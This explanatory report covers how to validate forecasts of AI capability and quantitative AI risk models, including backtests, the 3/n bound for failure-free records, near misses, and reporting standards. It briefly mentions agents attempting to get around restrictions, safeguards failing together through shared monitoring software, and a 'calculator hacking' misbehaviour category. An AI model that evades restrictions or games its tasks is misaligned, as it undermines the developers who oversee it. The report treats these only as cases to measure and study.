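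Refusing to forecast is also a choice, as the modellers say, but that does not show that a detailed model is more accurate than a simple trend or a rough guess. Only comparing their records could show that, and so far the record is mixed. Events have moved at about 65% to 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, while METR's 207-day trend was too slow.

A model that has been corrected can still be useful, but users can rely more on a decision that stays the same across all reasonable versions of the model than on one that depends on a particular version. Someone who would change plans at a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 should have done so under both the original figure and the corrected one, whereas someone who would act only above 50% would have acted on a figure that the modellers later withdrew.

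### Why a good fit cannot verify a model

Checking a model against existing data also has limits. In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify, or prove true, a numerical model of an open system. An open system, such as the groundwater under a landfill, depends on conditions nobody can fully measure or control. Different models can fit the same measurements, and two errors in one model can cancel, as they did in some climate projections of the 1970s. Agreement with data can therefore confirm a model to some degree, but further tests can always reveal a fault.

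A model does not need to be true for a user to act on its predictions. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, point out that engineers routinely use Newtonian mechanics even though it is strictly false, because its errors do not significantly affect their predictions. They argue that it makes no sense to call a model valid in general, since the same model can predict one quantity well and another badly. Researchers should instead ask whether a particular prediction is valid for a particular decision.

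It is hard to judge whether a forecast is good enough to act on when nobody has yet observed the quantity it predicts. Comparing the model with other quantities is necessary but not sufficient. Oliver and colleagues accept an extrapolation if the model combines a highly reliable theory with less certain empirical parts, and uses those parts only within the range where researchers have tested them. For example, an engineer can predict how a new bridge will behave under a load it has never carried, because the laws of mechanics still apply and laboratory tests cover the forces that each piece of steel will experience. Researchers must also represent errors in the empirical parts where they arise, so that they can calculate how those errors affect the final prediction.

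Forecasts of AI capability do not meet this condition. No established theory explains why the time horizon should double at a steady rate, so the trend itself is the uncertain empirical part, and forecasters extend it beyond the range of the data. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and retested the same systems, the long-run growth rate held. Saks (2026) argues in *The Validation Crisis* that this supports the measurement but does not test whether the growth will continue for another two to five years.

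Saks, an engineer who builds trading systems, recommends backtests and wider intervals. A forecaster who tries many curves and publishes the best one will usually report too narrow an interval, because the calculation doesn't account for the other curves tried. Before doing the calculation, Saks predicted that correcting for this would widen the interval of one well-known forecast by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285.

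A backtest is most useful when it scores forecasts of the quantity the decision depends on, made as far ahead as the decision requires. If a company's plans depend on AI's time horizon two years from now, its analysts should score forecasts made two years before their outcomes. If the plans depend on how much research AI can do without help, a correct forecast of the time horizon is only indirect evidence.

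### When no failures have occurred

Some forecasts are about events that have never happened, and nobody should wait for those events just to test the forecasts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, contrasts AI with flooding, where analysts can compare a model with flood records. It notes that waiting for the outcomes needed to validate a model of AI disasters would defeat the model's purpose.

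A record without failures still limits how common they can be. If a failure has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is compatible with this result at the 95% level is the one that makes that chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 200,000 replies without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000. If people send a model 100 million messages a day, that rate would mean 1,500 failures a day. To show that a failure occurs less than once in ten million replies, a developer would need about 30 million replies without one (own arithmetic).

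The limit also holds only if the search detects every failure. If it detects half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. Williams and colleagues searched for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, made weaker assumptions and allowed for up to ten such kinds. This raised the upper limit from about 3/n to 20/n, or from 0.4 to 2.9 per 100,000 (own arithmetic).

Trials must also resemble the situations in which the system will be used. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be consistent with an annual probability of 26% (own arithmetic), even if the risk were the same every year, which is implausible for a technology that changes every few months.

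Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the imbalance, to learn more from the same number of trials. Suppose all failures occur in an identifiable 1% of conversations. Finding no failures in 200,000 of those conversations would put the upper limit on the overall failure rate at 1.5 in ten million, a hundred times lower than with an ordinary sample of the same size (own arithmetic). This limit is wrong if failures also occur in conversations that the developer thought were safe.

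### Components and near misses

Researchers can also test parts of a causal chain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests comparing a model's estimates with randomized controlled trials of specific risk scenarios. For instance, a trial could give half the participants an AI assistant and measure how much more often that half completes one step of a simulated attack. If the model assumed that AI doubles the success rate and the trial finds that AI raises it by a tenth, the model's estimate for that step is probably too high. The trial would not show how often real attackers try, or whether a newer AI system would help more.

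Testing each component separately can also miss connections between them. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails in 1% of tests. If the failures are independent, the safeguards fail together once in 10,000 cases. If the second fails in half of the cases where the first does, perhaps because both rely on the same monitoring software, they fail together once in 200 cases (own arithmetic). Evaluators have to test the safeguards together to find out how often both fail.

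Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide data sooner. The AI Incident Database collects reports of both actual and near harms, according to *RiskLens* (2026), which describes a method for finding past incidents relevant to a new product. If 300 near misses of one kind led to no serious harm, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the chance of serious harm per near miss (own arithmetic). However, people choose which incidents to report, and the database does not record how often similar systems worked safely. A rise in reports could mean more failures, more use or more attention from journalists.

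Precursors, the conditions or events that usually come before a failure, are even easier to count. A developer could record how often an agent tries to get around a restriction, even if the restriction holds every time. The developer could then test a forecast of that rate, but would still be relying on an untested estimate of how likely an attempt is to lead to disaster. Restrictions that have stopped every attempt by current systems might not stop a more capable system.

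### Quantitative models of AI risk

Some researchers combine such estimates into a figure for total harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine models of cyberattacks, developed mainly at the organization SaferAI. Each multiplies four factors:

$$\text{annual damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

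Each factor is first estimated for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how the factors would change if the attackers had an AI system with a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts did this for one attack scenario, and language models playing the role of experts did it for all nine scenarios. By these estimates, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

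Analysts can compare the inputs with attack statistics, but the data are poor. Attackers publish little, victims do not always report attacks, and records of failed attempts are especially rare. The four factors are also multiplied together, so their errors compound. If each is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the total is typically wrong by a factor of four. If all four are too high by a factor of two, the total is 16 times too high (own arithmetic).

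A check on the inputs revealed a likely fault in two scenarios, where the estimated damage fell when attackers used AI. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to language-model estimates that treated current tools as a hindrance to skilled attackers, and partly to ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than for attacks without AI. Narrowing a range that is skewed towards high values lowers its mean even if the median stays the same. For example, a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 has a mean of 3.1 if the standard deviation of its logarithm is 1.5, but only 1.3 if it is 0.75 (own arithmetic). Part of the apparent fall in risk could therefore come from how the estimators expressed their uncertainty.

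The language models used as experts gave lower estimates of total risk than the human experts for the one attack that both groups assessed, and the gap grew as the assumed AI became more capable. The human experts also became less certain at higher capability levels, while the language models' uncertainty showed no clear pattern. Such disagreements show where more evidence is needed, though the estimates could still have been wrong if the two groups had agreed. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

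Insurers also have few outcomes against which to check their forecasts. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses records of other losses, such as cyber insurance claims, to check how large losses from AI agents might be, but not how often they will occur. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also draws on the costs of similar incidents that did not involve AI, and warns that tables of past losses will quickly become outdated. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes continually updating a system's estimated risk based on its behaviour in use. This can quickly correct estimates for common failures, but ordinary behaviour may provide little evidence about a rare disaster.

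When a forecast cannot be checked against outcomes, researchers can vary the model's inputs and see whether the same ones remain most important. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes this as a test of internal coherence that does not guarantee accuracy. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) recommends treating the results of a poorly calibrated simulation as bounds under stated assumptions instead of real-world frequencies. These bounds can help compare two safeguards if the ranking holds when the assumptions change, but they cannot show that a risk is below a legal or company limit.

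### What a forecaster should report

A user can make these checks only if the forecaster publishes enough information. The right-hand column lists an error or weakness that each item would help reveal.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The forecasts as they stood before the outcomes, with the date of every later change | After OpenAI corrected a copying error, the p-value for its simulation against the previous model's rates rose from 0.20 to 0.66 |
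| The score of a naive baseline on the same cases | Across all 20 categories, GPT-5.2's rates predicted GPT-5.4's slightly better than the simulation did |
| A plot of every predicted-observed pair with the identity line | The five invented pairs have a correlation of 0.99, but predicting 30 every time would be more accurate |
| The slope and intercept with their intervals, and which variable is on which axis | Three forecasts of METR's time horizon gave a slope of 1.8, with an interval from about −5 to 8 |
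| The bias, in the units of the outcome | One set of American consumption forecasts had an r² of 0.995 but was $8.8 billion too low on average |
| The largest errors as well as the typical one | The simulation's median error for GPT-5.4 was 1.5x, but its error for calculator hacking was 21x |
| Results for each subgroup that matters to the decision | A predicted risk of 10% for everyone can match the overall rate even if the true risk is 5% for men and 15% for women |
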